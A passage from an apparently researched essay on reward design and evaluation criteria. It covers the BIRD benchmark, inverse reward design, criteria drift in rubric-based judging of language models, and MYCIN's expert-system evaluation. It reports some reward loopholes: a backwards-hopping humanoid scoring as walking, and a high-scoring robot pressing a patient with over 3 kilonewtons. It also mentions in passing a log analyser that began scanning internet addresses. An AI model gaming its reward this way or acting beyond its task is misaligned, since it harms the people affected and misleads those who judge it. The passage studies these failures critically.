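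For example, suppose a language model gives two answers equally often, with scores of 0.50 and 0.52. The variance of its reward is only 0.0001, so training would be slow. If another language model's two equally common answers score 0.1 and 0.9 under the same reward model, the variance is 0.16, or 1,600 times as large. Razin and colleagues proved that different language models can need different reward models, though this proof used a simplified model in which each possible answer has its own adjustable number. Their experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters agreed with the theory. In some of them, training on a substitute reward improved the model more than training on the true reward.

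The best reward may even change as a single agent learns. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) describes a method in which a teacher keeps adjusting the reward to the learner's current behaviour. Nobody could finish writing such a reward before training starts, although the task can stay the same throughout.

### When a language model writes the reward

Engineers now use language models to automate the trial and error. The model writes a reward as code, an agent trains on it, and the language model revises the code after feedback on the result. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) introduced BIRD, a benchmark for comparing such methods. The paper tested six published methods on 21 simulated robot tasks, with the same learning algorithm for every method within each suite of tasks. REvolve did best in three of the four suites, and RDA did best in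 the fourth. The paper also introduced two new methods built from simple parts, which ranked first and second overall.

On two of the suites, the researchers also measured the distance between the rewards from four of the methods and the reference reward that came with each task. Further rounds of revision did not generally bring the rewards closer to the reference, and closeness was almost uncorrelated with the trained agents' scores. One would expect this from the optimal reward problem, since a reward can train an agent well without resembling the one its designer would use to judge it.

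The researchers chose a modest learning algorithm for two of the suites. They explain that a stronger one solves several of the tasks under almost any reasonable reward, which would hide the differences between methods. The choice of reward may therefore matter less as learners improve, at least on tasks they can already master.

A high score didn't always mean the robot had done what people wanted. Two of the researchers watched 257 video clips and rated how fully each robot had completed its task. The table gives the rank correlation between their ratings and the benchmark scores, where 1 means both put the clips in the same order.

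| Suite | What the robots do | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | An arm moves objects, doors and drawers | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo | Simple bodies run, swim, reach or balance | 0.57 |
| Assistax | An arm helps a patient | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench | A humanoid walks or crawls | 0.26 |

A low correlation doesn't show whether the raters or the scores were wrong. In Assistax, the raters often couldn't see whether the tool was touching the patient, so the benchmark scores may have been more accurate than the ratings. But one robot scored well on the reference reward for scratching an itch even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with over 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

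In HumanoidBench, the fault was more clearly in the reward. The walking reward favours an upright posture, a speed near one metre per second and low effort. The researchers hand-wrote a program that makes the humanoid hop while facing backwards, and it earned about as much reward as the high-scoring trained robots. Since this program hadn't learned anything, a learning algorithm can't have caused the loophole. Whoever wrote the reward presumably assumed that an upright humanoid moving at that speed would be walking.

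Both raters co-wrote the study and knew its purpose, and the researchers acknowledge that their ratings may not represent other people's preferences, so the correlations are only rough estimates. The hopping robot is stronger evidence, because anyone can see that it isn't walking.

### Reading a reward as evidence

If designers often write flawed rewards, a robot might do better not to take them literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the robot treat a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind. Stuart Russell, a co-author, recommends building machines that are uncertain about their objectives, and this proposal is one way to do that.

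In one example, an engineer, Alice, writes a reward for a robot that must reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She expects only grass and dirt paths, so she doesn't mention lava. The robot then encounters lava, and if it takes the reward literally, it may drive straight in.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers tend to write rewards that work well where they expect the robot to operate. If *w* is the written reward, *w*\* the true one and *M* the world that the designer had in mind, then

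the probability of *w*, given *w*\* and *M*, is proportional to exp(*βV*),

where *V* is the true score that the designer expects a robot following *w* to get in *M*, and *β* reflects how good the designer is at writing rewards. The robot uses this rule to work backwards from *w* to the possible values of *w*\*.

Suppose that either Alice doesn't mind lava or she would deduct 100 points for crossing it, and the robot doesn't know which. The world she wrote the reward for contained no lava, so her reward would have worked equally well in both cases and doesn't help the robot tell them apart. If each step loses 1 point, and the route across the lava takes 5 steps while the way round takes 9, the direct route scores −5 or −105 and the detour scores −9 either way. A robot that plans for the worst case takes the detour. In simulations, robots that planned this way crossed lava less often than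 robots that followed the written reward literally, even when they had no sensor category for lava.

This caution would also make the robot avoid something good but unfamiliar, such as a pot of gold. The method works only if the robot's list of possible rewards includes one close to the true reward. The simulated designers made simple errors, whereas the participants in Hungry Thirsty made a systematic error when they graded situations separately.

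Inverse reward design makes a written reward safer to use in a new place, but it doesn't make the reward independent of the agent. To calculate *V*, the robot needs to know how Alice expected it to behave. If she expected a clumsy robot, she might have set a high penalty for grass just to keep it on the path. If she expected a precise one, the same penalty would suggest that the grass itself matters. Another robot could use her reward properly only if it also had a record of the world and the robot she had in mind.

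### A measure that only judges

An authority can write a reward function in advance, as the rescaled metric in Hungry Thirsty shows. But it can't be sure that the function will train every learner well, and the best function for a limited learner may have to reward things that nobody wants for their own sake. A training signal whose content doesn't depend on the learner's design therefore often leads to worse performance.

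A measure used only for judging doesn't have this problem, because no agent has to learn from it. Booth and colleagues scored every agent by the same count of steps without hunger, and they needed that common score to show that rewards depend on the learner. Its definition was complete before any training began and doesn't involve algorithms, discounts or learning rates. Similarly, in the optimal reward problem, *R* changes with the learner while *F* stays fixed. A metric that is too sparse to learn from may still be the right way to judge an agent trained on something else.

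Engineers can blur this distinction without meaning to. Knox found that none of eight papers on self-driving cars that used shaped rewards explicitly separated the shaping from the true reward, and three reported the car's performance as its total reward. A score also influences the design, as well as evaluating it, once developers use it to choose between designs. The BIRD researchers developed one of their two new methods by comparing the scores of 24 configurations on four tasks. When they repeated the final ranking without those tasks, both new methods stayed on top.

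The measure can still be hard to write. In Hungry Thirsty, the simulator records whether the agent is hungry, so the metric is just a count of the time steps when it is not. Booth and colleagues acknowledge that in many other tasks it is hard to specify a metric at all. No simulator has a variable for whether a humanoid is walking properly, so the BIRD researchers had to judge by watching videos.

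## Do evaluators know their criteria before they see the output?

People can easily see that a hopping humanoid isn't walking, but much of what language models now produce is harder to judge, such as dietary advice, a hint for a maths student or a finished spreadsheet. These tasks have many acceptable answers, so people write down criteria for a good one. Several groups of researchers have found that the criteria change once people start reading the answers. If this can't be avoided, even a measure used only for judging can't be complete before the system exists.

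### How people grade open-ended output

Evaluators usually write their criteria as a rubric, a list of statements that an answer either passes or fails. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a general criterion, "include all relevant clinical facts", with one that asks for the right dose of acetaminophen for a 50-kilogram person. The dosage criterion is much easier to check, but it only works for one question, so experts have to write new criteria for every question.

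Developers apply a criterion to thousands of answers by turning it into an *assertion*, a small test that returns true or false. A few lines of code can check the length of an answer. For a quality such as tone, developers usually ask another language model to act as the judge. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) includes instructions for three ways of judging: marking one criterion at a time, marking the whole list at once, or giving a single overall score.

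Judges can be unreliable even when the criteria are good. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) kept 1,000 medical conversations and their answers fixed but reversed the meaning of the criterion. A judge that followed the criterion would have reversed its verdict every time, but the verdict reversed for only 16.8% of the answers from one model, Gemma, and 32.2% of those from another, Llama. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria, so errors in them may explain some of the failures.

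A better judge would fix that problem, but it wouldn't help people who don't yet know what they want the judge to look for.

### Nine developers and a hundred tweets

The term *criteria drift* comes from *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), which presents EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write assertions. A language model reads the developer's prompt and suggests criteria, which the developer can edit, then writes several candidate assertions for each criterion. Meanwhile, the developer marks sample outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the assertions that best match those marks.

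The match depends on two rates. Coverage, *C*, is the share of bad outputs that the assertions catch, and the false failure rate, *F*, is the share of good outputs that they wrongly reject. The alignment score is

2*C*(1 − *F*) / (*C* + 1 − *F*).

In a trial on product descriptions, EvalGen's four assertions caught 73% of the bad outputs and wrongly failed 39% of the good ones, for a combined score of 0.66. SPADE, an earlier tool that chose criteria without human input, scored 0.54 with nine assertions. On medical transcripts the two tools tied, though EvalGen used fewer assertions. Human help in choosing criteria was therefore useful, at least for leaving out unwanted tests.

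Shankar and colleagues then watched nine practitioners use EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each. The participants judged a language model that picked up to three well-known entities from each of 100 tweets and described them. Six began by asking for suggested criteria, and one wrote a criterion before asking for suggestions. The other two graded five to ten outputs first. While grading, one of these two found rules that weren't in the prompt. A participant who had not graded first said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before choosing criteria.

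Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new type of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. Another participant wasn't sure whether the model could list Nike when the tweet said "#Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Grading first didn't stop the drift, since people who had done so still refined their criteria as they graded more.

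Shankar and colleagues conclude that it is "impossible to completely determine evaluation criteria" before people judge the outputs. A study of nine people in one sitting can show that drift happens, but not that it is unavoidable. The researchers supplied the task, which participants could change, but only one did. Someone who extracted names from tweets for a living might have decided how to treat hashtags long before the study. Most participants also started from a language model's suggestions, and no comparison group spent the same time thinking hard about criteria without seeing any outputs.

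Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria might settle after an hour or two of grading, because participants had adapted their criteria to the outputs they saw, and different outputs would presumably change them again. This is plausible, but none of the participants graded long enough to test it.

### Dietitians, maths teachers and the people they help

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, deliberately separated the two stages. They recruited five registered dietitians, five maths teachers, and ten lay users who had either seen a dietitian or nutritionist or been tutored in maths. None of the experts had written criteria for a language model before. Five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did the same exercise.

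Each participant worked through three scenarios. The nutrition scenarios concerned breakfast cereal, Crohn's disease and weight loss. In the teaching scenarios, a model had to give a hint, respond to a student's error and explain quadratic equations. Participants read the prompt and spent about 10 minutes writing criteria. They then read three answers from different language models and spent about 15 minutes revising their criteria or adding new ones.

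The experts' first criteria drew on knowledge that wasn't in the prompt. One dietitian wanted any recommended cereal to have less than 20% of the daily value of added sugar and at least 10% of the daily value of fibre and of protein. Lay users cared more about whether they could follow and use the answer, and asked for plain language, bullet points and affordable food. The language models mostly restated the prompt. One, for instance, required "clear, actionable dietary advice" for a 25-year-old woman with Crohn's disease. The models were from 2024 and had minimal instructions, so newer ones might do better.

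Reading the answers changed what the experts wrote about. The table shows the average number of criteria per dietitian on some of the themes.

| Theme | Written before seeing answers | Added or revised afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Dietary information | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| Follow-up questions for the client | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Understandable output | 0 | 4.2 |
| Visual formatting | 0 | 1.4 |
| Encouragement | 0 | 0.8 |

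The last column leaves out criteria the dietitians kept unchanged, so the drop in criteria about follow-up questions doesn't mean they stopped wanting those questions. The zeros are more informative. No dietitian wrote a criterion about whether the client would understand the answer until they had answers to read. The maths teachers didn't mention formatting beforehand, but afterwards they averaged 1.8 criteria on it.

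Some of the new criteria were responses to mistakes. After one answer recommended diets that a dietitian considered potentially harmful, the dietitian added a rule against the paleo diet and carb cycling. Lay users also added criteria for things they found missing. The language models didn't do this, and tended to turn whatever was in the answers into a requirement. One model added that the answer should explain how refined grains relate to the glycemic index, while a dietitian added that it shouldn't use the term "glycemic index".

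In other respects the three groups converged. People and models alike added criteria for the headings, lists and friendly tone that they had just seen. After one answer began by telling the user that the cereal was a poor choice, a dietitian required answers to say "right away" whether a food was ideal. Szymanski and colleagues ask whether these changes are real criteria drift or closer to overfitting to a few examples.

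They recommend that experts write their criteria before seeing any output and, if there is money for it, return later to look for errors and omissions. Lay users would contribute during usability tests, and language models would draft routine checks in advance. Nobody has tried this plan, and the researchers did not test whether any group's criteria led to more reliable scores.

### Discovery or anchoring?

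Evaluators may be discovering what they wanted all along. The dietitian who banned the paleo diet surely disapproved of it before the interview but hadn't expected a machine to recommend it. If evaluators already hold their criteria in this way, looking at outputs makes the measure more accurate, and a measure written in advance is merely incomplete.

Alternatively, evaluators may be *anchored*, meaning that their judgement shifts towards whatever they see first. The participants who relaxed their rule on proper nouns may have lowered their standard to suit the machine. A measure that changes in this way becomes easier for the system it is supposed to test.

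*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) provides good evidence that anchoring can be strong. In an experiment, 410 annotators labelled quotations from community discussions about subjects such as vaccination, and some of them saw labels suggested by a language model. For one set of discussions, the researchers scored GPT-4's labels against the annotators' majority view using F1, which penalises both missed labels and wrongly added ones. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against people who had worked unaided and 0.79 against people who had seen its suggestions. But the annotators were crowdworkers who saw proposed labels, whereas a dietitian reading a machine's answer has professional knowledge to check it against.

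People also reward features that are easy to see. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators graded language models' answers over three rounds. They merged many criteria into a few overall impressions and tended to treat length and the number of references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible.

Ordinary inconsistency could also look like drift. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers at Duke University rate AI-generated research ideas, including one that they rated twice, typically about three weeks apart. The reliability of their overall ratings was 0.59, where 1 would be perfect agreement. One person's rating would have to move by about 4.4 points on a ten-point scale before we could be confident that their opinion had changed. Yet the weight that the group gave to originality, clarity and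 other qualities did not change significantly. People can apparently apply the same priorities inconsistently.

When a system is tuned to people's ratings, a shift in how they rate can look like an improvement in the system. Zhang and colleagues used the first round of ratings to choose better AI-generated ideas for the second, and the average rating rose by 0.29 points. But the rating of the unchanged idea rose by 0.44. After they corrected for that rise, the change was −0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.77 to 0.45, so the tuning may still have helped a little.

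Szymanski and colleagues' results can't separate discovery from anchoring, because everyone working on a scenario saw the same three answers. A better experiment would vary what people see. Suppose 60 dietitians write criteria from the prompt alone and are then divided at random into three groups:

- One group reads answers that open with a verdict on the food, and some of these answers recommend the paleo diet.
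- Another reads answers that put the verdict at the end and never mention paleo.
- The third gets no answers, only the same extra time to think.

Everyone then sees the criteria from all the groups, without being told where they came from, and marks the ones they accept. If the first group discovered its rule against paleo, most dietitians in the other groups should accept it too. If the group was instead anchored on verdicts that came before its criteria, its members should accept the rule much more often than the others do. The third group would show how much people can work out by thinking for longer, and repeating the marking a few weeks later would measure ordinary inconsistency. Zhang and colleagues propose a related design, in which some people would rate ideas chosen to match their earlier ratings and others ideas chosen to go against them.

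The results could well differ between criteria. The dietitians may also have had no prior opinion about where a verdict should go, and so nothing to discover. Even if the new rule came from anchoring, it could still be a good one, since people often learn what is good from an example. To find out, someone would have to check whether clients understand the advice better when the verdict comes first.

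### Criteria from the differences between attempts

*RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses criteria drift as a method. Its system compares several attempts at the same task and looks for differences that the rubric misses, rather than waiting for a person to notice them while grading.

In their example, a user asks for a "Total" column on one sheet of a workbook and wants the other sheets left unchanged. The rubric checks that the column exists, that the sums are right and that no other sheet was modified. One attempt uses formulas, and another pastes in the same numbers, which won't update if somebody corrects a sales figure. Both get full marks. A third uses formulas but also restyles a heading on another sheet, and the rubric doesn't make clear whether that counts as a modification.

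Hasanbeig and colleagues look for four defects:

- **Unfairness.** Attempts that do what the user wanted still fail the criterion.
- **Incompleteness.** Attempts differ in a way that matters, but no criterion covers it, as with the formulas and the pasted numbers.
- **Non-discrimination.** Every attempt passes the criterion, or every attempt fails it.
- **Non-checkability.** The judge can't settle the criterion from the evidence, as with the restyled heading.

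RubricCraft has language models make the attempts, grade them, diagnose defects and repair the rubric. The repaired rubric goes through the same checks and is frozen for later use once it passes. If a criterion doesn't distinguish between systems, that is only a warning sign, because a safety requirement can be essential even if every current system meets it. A rubric that kept only the criteria on which systems differ would depend on which systems exist, as the ARC tests do.

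The researchers tested RubricCraft on 259 spreadsheet tasks, each attempted by three leading models. They compared its rubrics with those a language model wrote from only the task and the original workbook, and used the same judge for both. They counted an output as wrong if fewer than 80% of the cells that should have changed matched the benchmark's reference solution.

| | RubricCraft | Rubric from the task alone |
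|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs passed | 29.5% | 42.6% |
| Outputs failed although the benchmark's own checker accepted them | 0% | 2.6% |
| Outputs failed although at least 95% of those cells were right | 2.4% | 6.6% |

Hasanbeig and colleagues attribute these gains to the way RubricCraft writes its first draft, which includes looking at how the reference solution differs from the original workbook. The competing rubrics were written without that information. The gains don't come from comparing attempts, since the main version of RubricCraft used only one attempt per task. Its first drafts also did about as well as its repaired rubrics. On GPT-6 Astra's outputs, the drafts passed 32.7% of the wrong ones and the repaired rubrics passed 32.1%.

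Another version did compare attempts, from three families of models. The rubrics it repaired covered 48.6% of the benchmark's required fixes, up from 38.5% before the repairs. AI agents audited 19 of the repairs that only this version had made and judged that 11 improved the rubric, four were neutral and four made it worse. They also found that the reference solution was wrong in 11 of the 19 tasks, so disagreement with it was sometimes a good sign.

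But some of the bad repairs accepted a mistake that all three models had made. Comparing attempts can't reveal an error they all share, and may lead the system to treat it as correct. This resembles anchoring, though no human evaluator is involved. The researchers also checked these repairs on the same outputs that the rubrics later graded, so they don't claim that the gains would carry over to new outputs.

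### What remains of independence

A measure based on a system's outputs can't be written before the system exists, but it can still be independent of the system in content and authorship. A rule against recommending the paleo diet, for example, applies to the advice regardless of how the system produced it, and a dietitian can write the rule instead of the developer. Both kinds of independence are weaker than they look, because the system's answers influenced which rules the dietitian thought of, and the developer may have chosen which answers the dietitian saw.

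*CriticGen* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which a language model writes a new rubric for each answer after reading it. Human raters scored these rubrics higher than a fixed rubric on a five-point scale, both for relevance (3.97 vs. 3.33) and for coverage (4.24 vs. 4.03). Writing a rubric for each answer may be a good way to give feedback on a draft, but it is a poor way to compare two systems, because their answers to the same question could be judged by different criteria.

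Evaluators can recover some independence by writing criteria from one set of outputs, freezing them and using them to score another set. The frozen criteria are complete before any later system is built, but they may miss failures that the earlier system never had. For example, if the team whose log analyser began scanning internet addresses had frozen its criteria the week before, those criteria might not have covered the scanning.

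Skalnes and colleagues offer a way to check a machine-written rubric against one that experts wrote separately. They had a language model edit its answers to 105 health questions until they satisfied every criterion in a machine-written rubric, and then graded the edited answers on physicians' criteria. The score is

(physicians' criteria passed after editing − physicians' criteria passed before) / physicians' criteria failed before.

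If an answer passed six of a physician's ten criteria before editing and seven afterwards, the score is 1/4. The researchers found no improvement on the physicians' criteria with rubrics from Qwen3.8-27B, a small model, and a small improvement with rubrics from Opus 5, a leading model. But making answers fail the machine-written criteria also made them substantially worse by the physicians' standard. These rubrics would therefore be more useful for detecting when a system has got worse than as a target for improving it. The models wrote these rubrics from the questions alone, but the same check would work for rubrics built from outputs.

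A simpler precaution is to keep the original criteria and report scores on both the original and the revised lists. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub et al., 2026), a checklist for people who use language models as judges, includes a question about whether evaluators changed their criteria after adjusting the judge. Suppose a dietitian writes 20 criteria in advance and adds five after reading answers from model A. Model A passes 14 of the first 20 and all five new ones, while model B passes 16 and two. B leads 16 to 14 on the original list, but A leads 19 to 18 on the full one. The full list is probably the better measure if the new criteria rule out harmful diets, but if they describe the layout of A's answers, A may have won only because the dietitian saw its answers first.

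## What happened when engineers took their specifications from human experts?

In the 1970s and 1980s, AI researchers asked experts to explain how they reached their decisions. That is harder than writing a rubric, for which a dietitian, for example, only has to describe good advice. A *knowledge engineer* interviewed a physician, a chemist or a designer of photocopiers and turned the answers into rules for an expert system. Experts usually also judged whether the program's advice was good. Expert systems were therefore an early and demanding test of independence in authorship.

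### From a physician's remark to a rule

MYCIN, which a team at Stanford University developed in the 1970s, advised physicians on antibiotics for serious infections. Newell, in the *Foreword* to a book about the project, called it the "granddaddy of expert systems". It eventually had about 500 rules. Van Melle, in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, gives one that helps to identify an organism grown from a patient's sample. In plain English, it runs:

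If the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and anaerobic, then there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is *Bacteroides*.

"Gram-negative" describes the result of a staining test, and an anaerobic organism grows without oxygen. The 0.6 is a *certainty factor*, on a scale from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Facts about the patient have certainty factors too. Suppose the laboratory is sure of the stain and the shape but only 0.8 certain that the organism is anaerobic. MYCIN multiplies the lowest of the three values, 0.8, by 0.6 to get a certainty of 0.48 that the organism is *Bacteroides*.

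The engineers supplied this arithmetic. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter in the same book, the physicians Cohen and Axline said that an observation "suggests" a conclusion or "lends credence to" it. The engineers needed a way to add up these remarks when several rules applied.

*Knowledge Engineering*, another chapter, shows how the 1974 version of MYCIN accepted a new rule in near-English. The user typed that if an organism was an anaerobic gram-negative rod from the blood, and "you think the portal was the GI tract" (it entered the body through the gut), then it was "probably" a *Bacteroides*, with a certainty of 9 out of 10. The program printed its version of the rule for approval, replacing "probably" with 0.9 and omitting "you think". The rule no longer mentioned doubt about the portal, though physicians could still express that doubt during a consultation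 by attaching a certainty to their answer about it.

The new rule also overlaps with the older one. When two rules supported the same conclusion with certainties *a* and *b*, MYCIN combined them as

*a* + *b*(1 − *a*).

Any organism that satisfies the new rule also satisfies the older one, so a program with both rules would reach 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.96. The user who answered 9 out of 10 presumably meant 0.9 in total. To get that total, the user would have had to answer 7.5, which nobody could know without having seen the other rule and the formula. Later software for building expert systems warned its users about such overlaps.

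The exact values of MYCIN's certainty factors seem to have mattered little in practice, and the medical content of its rules mattered more. *The Problem of Evaluation* reports that Clancey and Cooper tried a wide range of intervals for the certainty factors, and that MYCIN's decisions hardly changed.

### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

Stanford researchers had found with DENDRAL, an earlier program that worked out the structure of chemical compounds, that putting an expert's knowledge into a program delayed the rest of the work. This problem became known as the *knowledge acquisition bottleneck*.

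*Knowledge Engineering* describes the cycle that the MYCIN team followed. The expert says which rules to add or change. The engineer changes them, reruns some old cases to check that nothing else has broken, and discusses any problems with the expert. The expert then tries new cases until one goes wrong, and they start again. They stop when a substantial number of cases cause no trouble. The team worked this way because nobody could define the necessary knowledge as one complete block, and Partridge and Wilks later recommended a similar method for a similar reason.

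The hardest stage came before any rules were written, when the expert and the engineer had to agree on what kinds of things the program would deal with, such as cultures, organisms and drugs. This was hard because the engineer knew much less about the subject, and the words that specialists use with novices are probably too loose for solving difficult problems.

Some experts wanted to see similar rules before they chose a certainty for a new one, and some needed to know how a rule would affect the whole solution. The team had assumed that a physician could add a rule without looking at the others or knowing how the program would use it. Van Melle adds that newcomers often had trouble with the way the program reasoned backwards, from a question such as the organism's identity to the rules that might answer it. They soon learned to arrange their knowledge to suit the program, and a few felt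 that writing rules had made their own decisions more consistent. The rules therefore partly describe how physicians thought after working on the program.

One expert system grew partly because the company using it changed what it wanted. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) describes R1, which checked orders for VAX computers from the Digital Equipment Corporation and worked out how the parts should fit together. R1 grew from roughly 750 rules in its first prototype to about 3,500 after more than 50 person-years of work. Just under half of the added rules refined what the program already did, about 35% covered other types of computer, and about 15% extended the task itself, to matters such as the layout of cables. More interviews about the original task would not have produced the rules in the last two groups.

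R1 was a success, and by 1986 it configured over 97% of VAX-11 orders. Unlike MYCIN's builders, R1's could find mistakes without asking an expert's opinion, because a wrong computer order left the customer waiting for a missing part.

### What Forsythe saw in the laboratories

For *Engineering Knowledge*, a 1993 article, the anthropologist Diana Forsythe observed and interviewed knowledge engineers at several academic laboratories. Roy summarises her findings in *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, a student paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The engineers thought it almost obvious what knowledge was. They believed that experts had it and novices lacked it, that it worked like formal rules, and that it was in the expert's mind, where an interview could reach it. Social scientists, by contrast, tend to think that much of what people know depends on the situation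 and on the organisation around them. They also watch people at work, because what people do often differs from what they say they do.

Suppose a specialist always phones the laboratory before trusting a result from the night shift. The specialist may not think of the call as medical knowledge, and an engineer who asks how to treat meningitis won't hear about it, though someone who spent a week on the ward would probably notice the calls.

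In a companion article, *The construction of work in artificial intelligence* (1993), Forsythe noticed that the engineers were just as selective about their own jobs, and used the word "work" for only some of what they did. Expert systems had a well-known tendency to "fall off the knowledge cliff", as the engineers put it, when given a case they didn't cover. Forsythe thought this was partly due to the engineers' assumptions about what counted as work, and so about what to ask, though the engineers considered it a purely technical problem.

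Fleck responded to *Engineering Knowledge* in *Knowing Engineers?*, and Forsythe replied in *STS (Re)constructs Anthropology* (STS is science and technology studies). As her title indicates, the argument had by then extended to anthropology.

Roy objects that the rule format was more to blame than the engineers' beliefs. People who have to store everything as rules will come to define knowledge as rules, and researchers elsewhere in AI had written openly about what any representation leaves out. Clancey's *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* supports this, describing structural, strategic and support knowledge that MYCIN's rules left implicit. The *Bacteroides* rule, for example, omits the reason those three findings point to that organism. The physicians could no doubt have explained a good deal of it, but the format had no place for their explanation. Still, a richer format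 would not have captured the phone call to the laboratory, because nobody would have mentioned it.

Forsythe also criticised engineers for relying on a single expert and treating that person's knowledge as the whole field's. According to Roy, most systems were built this way, but some of the best known were not. MYCIN's builders drew on several specialists, published cases and hundreds of records from three hospitals. Bobrow and colleagues describe Pride, a Xerox program that helped engineers design the path paper takes through a copier. Its builders found that the knowledge was spread over many people. Some engineers produced plausible designs but couldn't analyse them, while others mainly analysed their colleagues' designs, so the project consulted two experts, one in design and one in analysis.

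### Knowing more than one can tell

The philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the best-known account of why interviews don't capture everything an expert knows. *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, we can recognise a friend's face in a crowd but can't say how. This is *tacit knowledge*, which a skilled person can use but cannot fully put into words.

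A machine could still have such knowledge, as Polanyi's own example of riding a bicycle shows. To correct a given angle of imbalance, a cyclist has to steer along a curve whose radius grows with the square of the speed, so doubling the speed quadruples the radius. Hardly any cyclists know this, but a physicist can work it out without asking one, and an engineer can program it into a robot. Polanyi observed that knowing the formula doesn't teach anybody to ride. That is true of people because they can't do the calculation while riding, but a computer can do it while steering.

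Machines can also learn from examples what nobody can state. *Knowledge Engineering* mentions several early programs that derived rules from recorded cases, and computers now recognise faces although no one ever explained to them how. An expert's inability to describe a skill shows a limit of interviewing, but it is very weak evidence that a machine can't learn the skill.

Someone still has to judge which examples are right. A physician may manage this without being able to explain the judgment, just as we can recognize a friend's face even if we can't say how. The physician's judgment is then the performance measure, and it is only as good as physicians' agreement with one another and with their own earlier judgments.

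### Ten patients and eight judges

The MYCIN team counted the program as correct if it agreed with the experts, even if they all turned out to be wrong. *The Problem of Evaluation* explains why the team decided against scoring prescriptions by what happened to the patient. Some patients die after the best available treatment, and some recover after the wrong one. The laboratory may also eventually find a rare organism that no specialist would have suspected.

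In two early studies, specialists approved of about 75% of MYCIN's advice on blood infections. This disappointed its developers, who wanted a majority of experts to approve in at least 90% of cases before anyone used the program on patients. But the specialists knew they were judging a computer, and one objected that the program couldn't adequately assess how sick the patient was. No one knew what score a human specialist would have received, either.

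Yu, Fagan and colleagues dealt with both problems in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, an edited version of a 1979 journal article. A physician who didn't know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult cases of meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain, from the records of a county hospital. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford then recommended drugs from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received, which made ten prescriptions per case.

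Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on the disease, evaluated the ten prescriptions. They were asked to write down their own choice first. Then they marked each prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative or not acceptable. They didn't know who had written which prescription, or that one of the prescribers was a program.

| Prescriber | Share of 80 ratings that were acceptable | Cases approved by a majority (of 10) | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable organism |
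|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty member 1 | 62.5% | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 2 | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 3 | 57.5% | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty member 4 | 55% | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty member 5 | 42.5% | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

The five faculty specialists averaged 55.5%. MYCIN beat the best of them by two ratings out of 80, so it is fair to conclude that it chose drugs about as well as good specialists did. Yu and colleagues reach much the same conclusion and name the small number of cases as the study's main limitation.

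The treatment actually given shows why the last column would make a poor measure by itself. The county hospital's physicians never missed a treatable organism, but they tended to prescribe several broad-spectrum drugs. In eight cases they gave two or three drugs, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough. A doctor who gave every patient every antibiotic would do well on a score that counted only missed organisms, much as the cleaner that dumped its dirt and picked it up again did well on Russell and Norvig's first measure.

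### When the judges disagree

MYCIN failed to win a majority in three cases. In one of them, a patient had meningococcal meningitis and MYCIN recommended penicillin. Four of the eight evaluators would have done the same. The other four would have added a second drug, chloramphenicol, until the laboratory had identified the organism, and they marked penicillin alone as unacceptable. MYCIN could have received anything from no marks to full marks for this case, depending on which of these evaluators were on the panel.

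Reed Letsinger, then a graduate student with the project, reexamined the ratings in 1979, and *The Problem of Evaluation* reports the results. On average, two evaluators agreed on whether a prescription was acceptable 59.1% of the time. Two people accepting prescriptions at random, at the evaluators' overall rate of 53.5%, would agree about half the time. For 53 of the 100 prescriptions, at most five of the eight evaluators gave the same verdict.

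Letsinger looked for a pattern that would let the team correct the scores. The team could have adjusted for some evaluators being stricter than others, but differences in strictness explained almost none of the disagreement. There were only slight signs of rival schools of thought. Evaluators also contradicted themselves in 37 of the 800 ratings, either by rejecting a treatment identical to their own or by giving identical treatments different marks. Some had apparently taken the doses into account, although the instructions told them not to.

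Letsinger also scored the evaluators' own choices by the ratings their colleagues had given the same treatments. The evaluators averaged 69.9%, and four of the eight did better than MYCIN. However, they could have turned the page and read the ten prescriptions before choosing, and the list may have reminded them of treatments. Current studies of criteria drift have a similar problem when evaluators see a machine's answers before they finish writing their criteria.

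The 90% target was therefore probably unrealistic for anyone. A divided panel can still separate good prescribers from bad ones, since the medical student came last by a wide margin. But a score of 65% means little unless we know how human specialists score with the same panel. The panel is also part of the measure, and the MYCIN team chose it.

### From extracting knowledge to designing together

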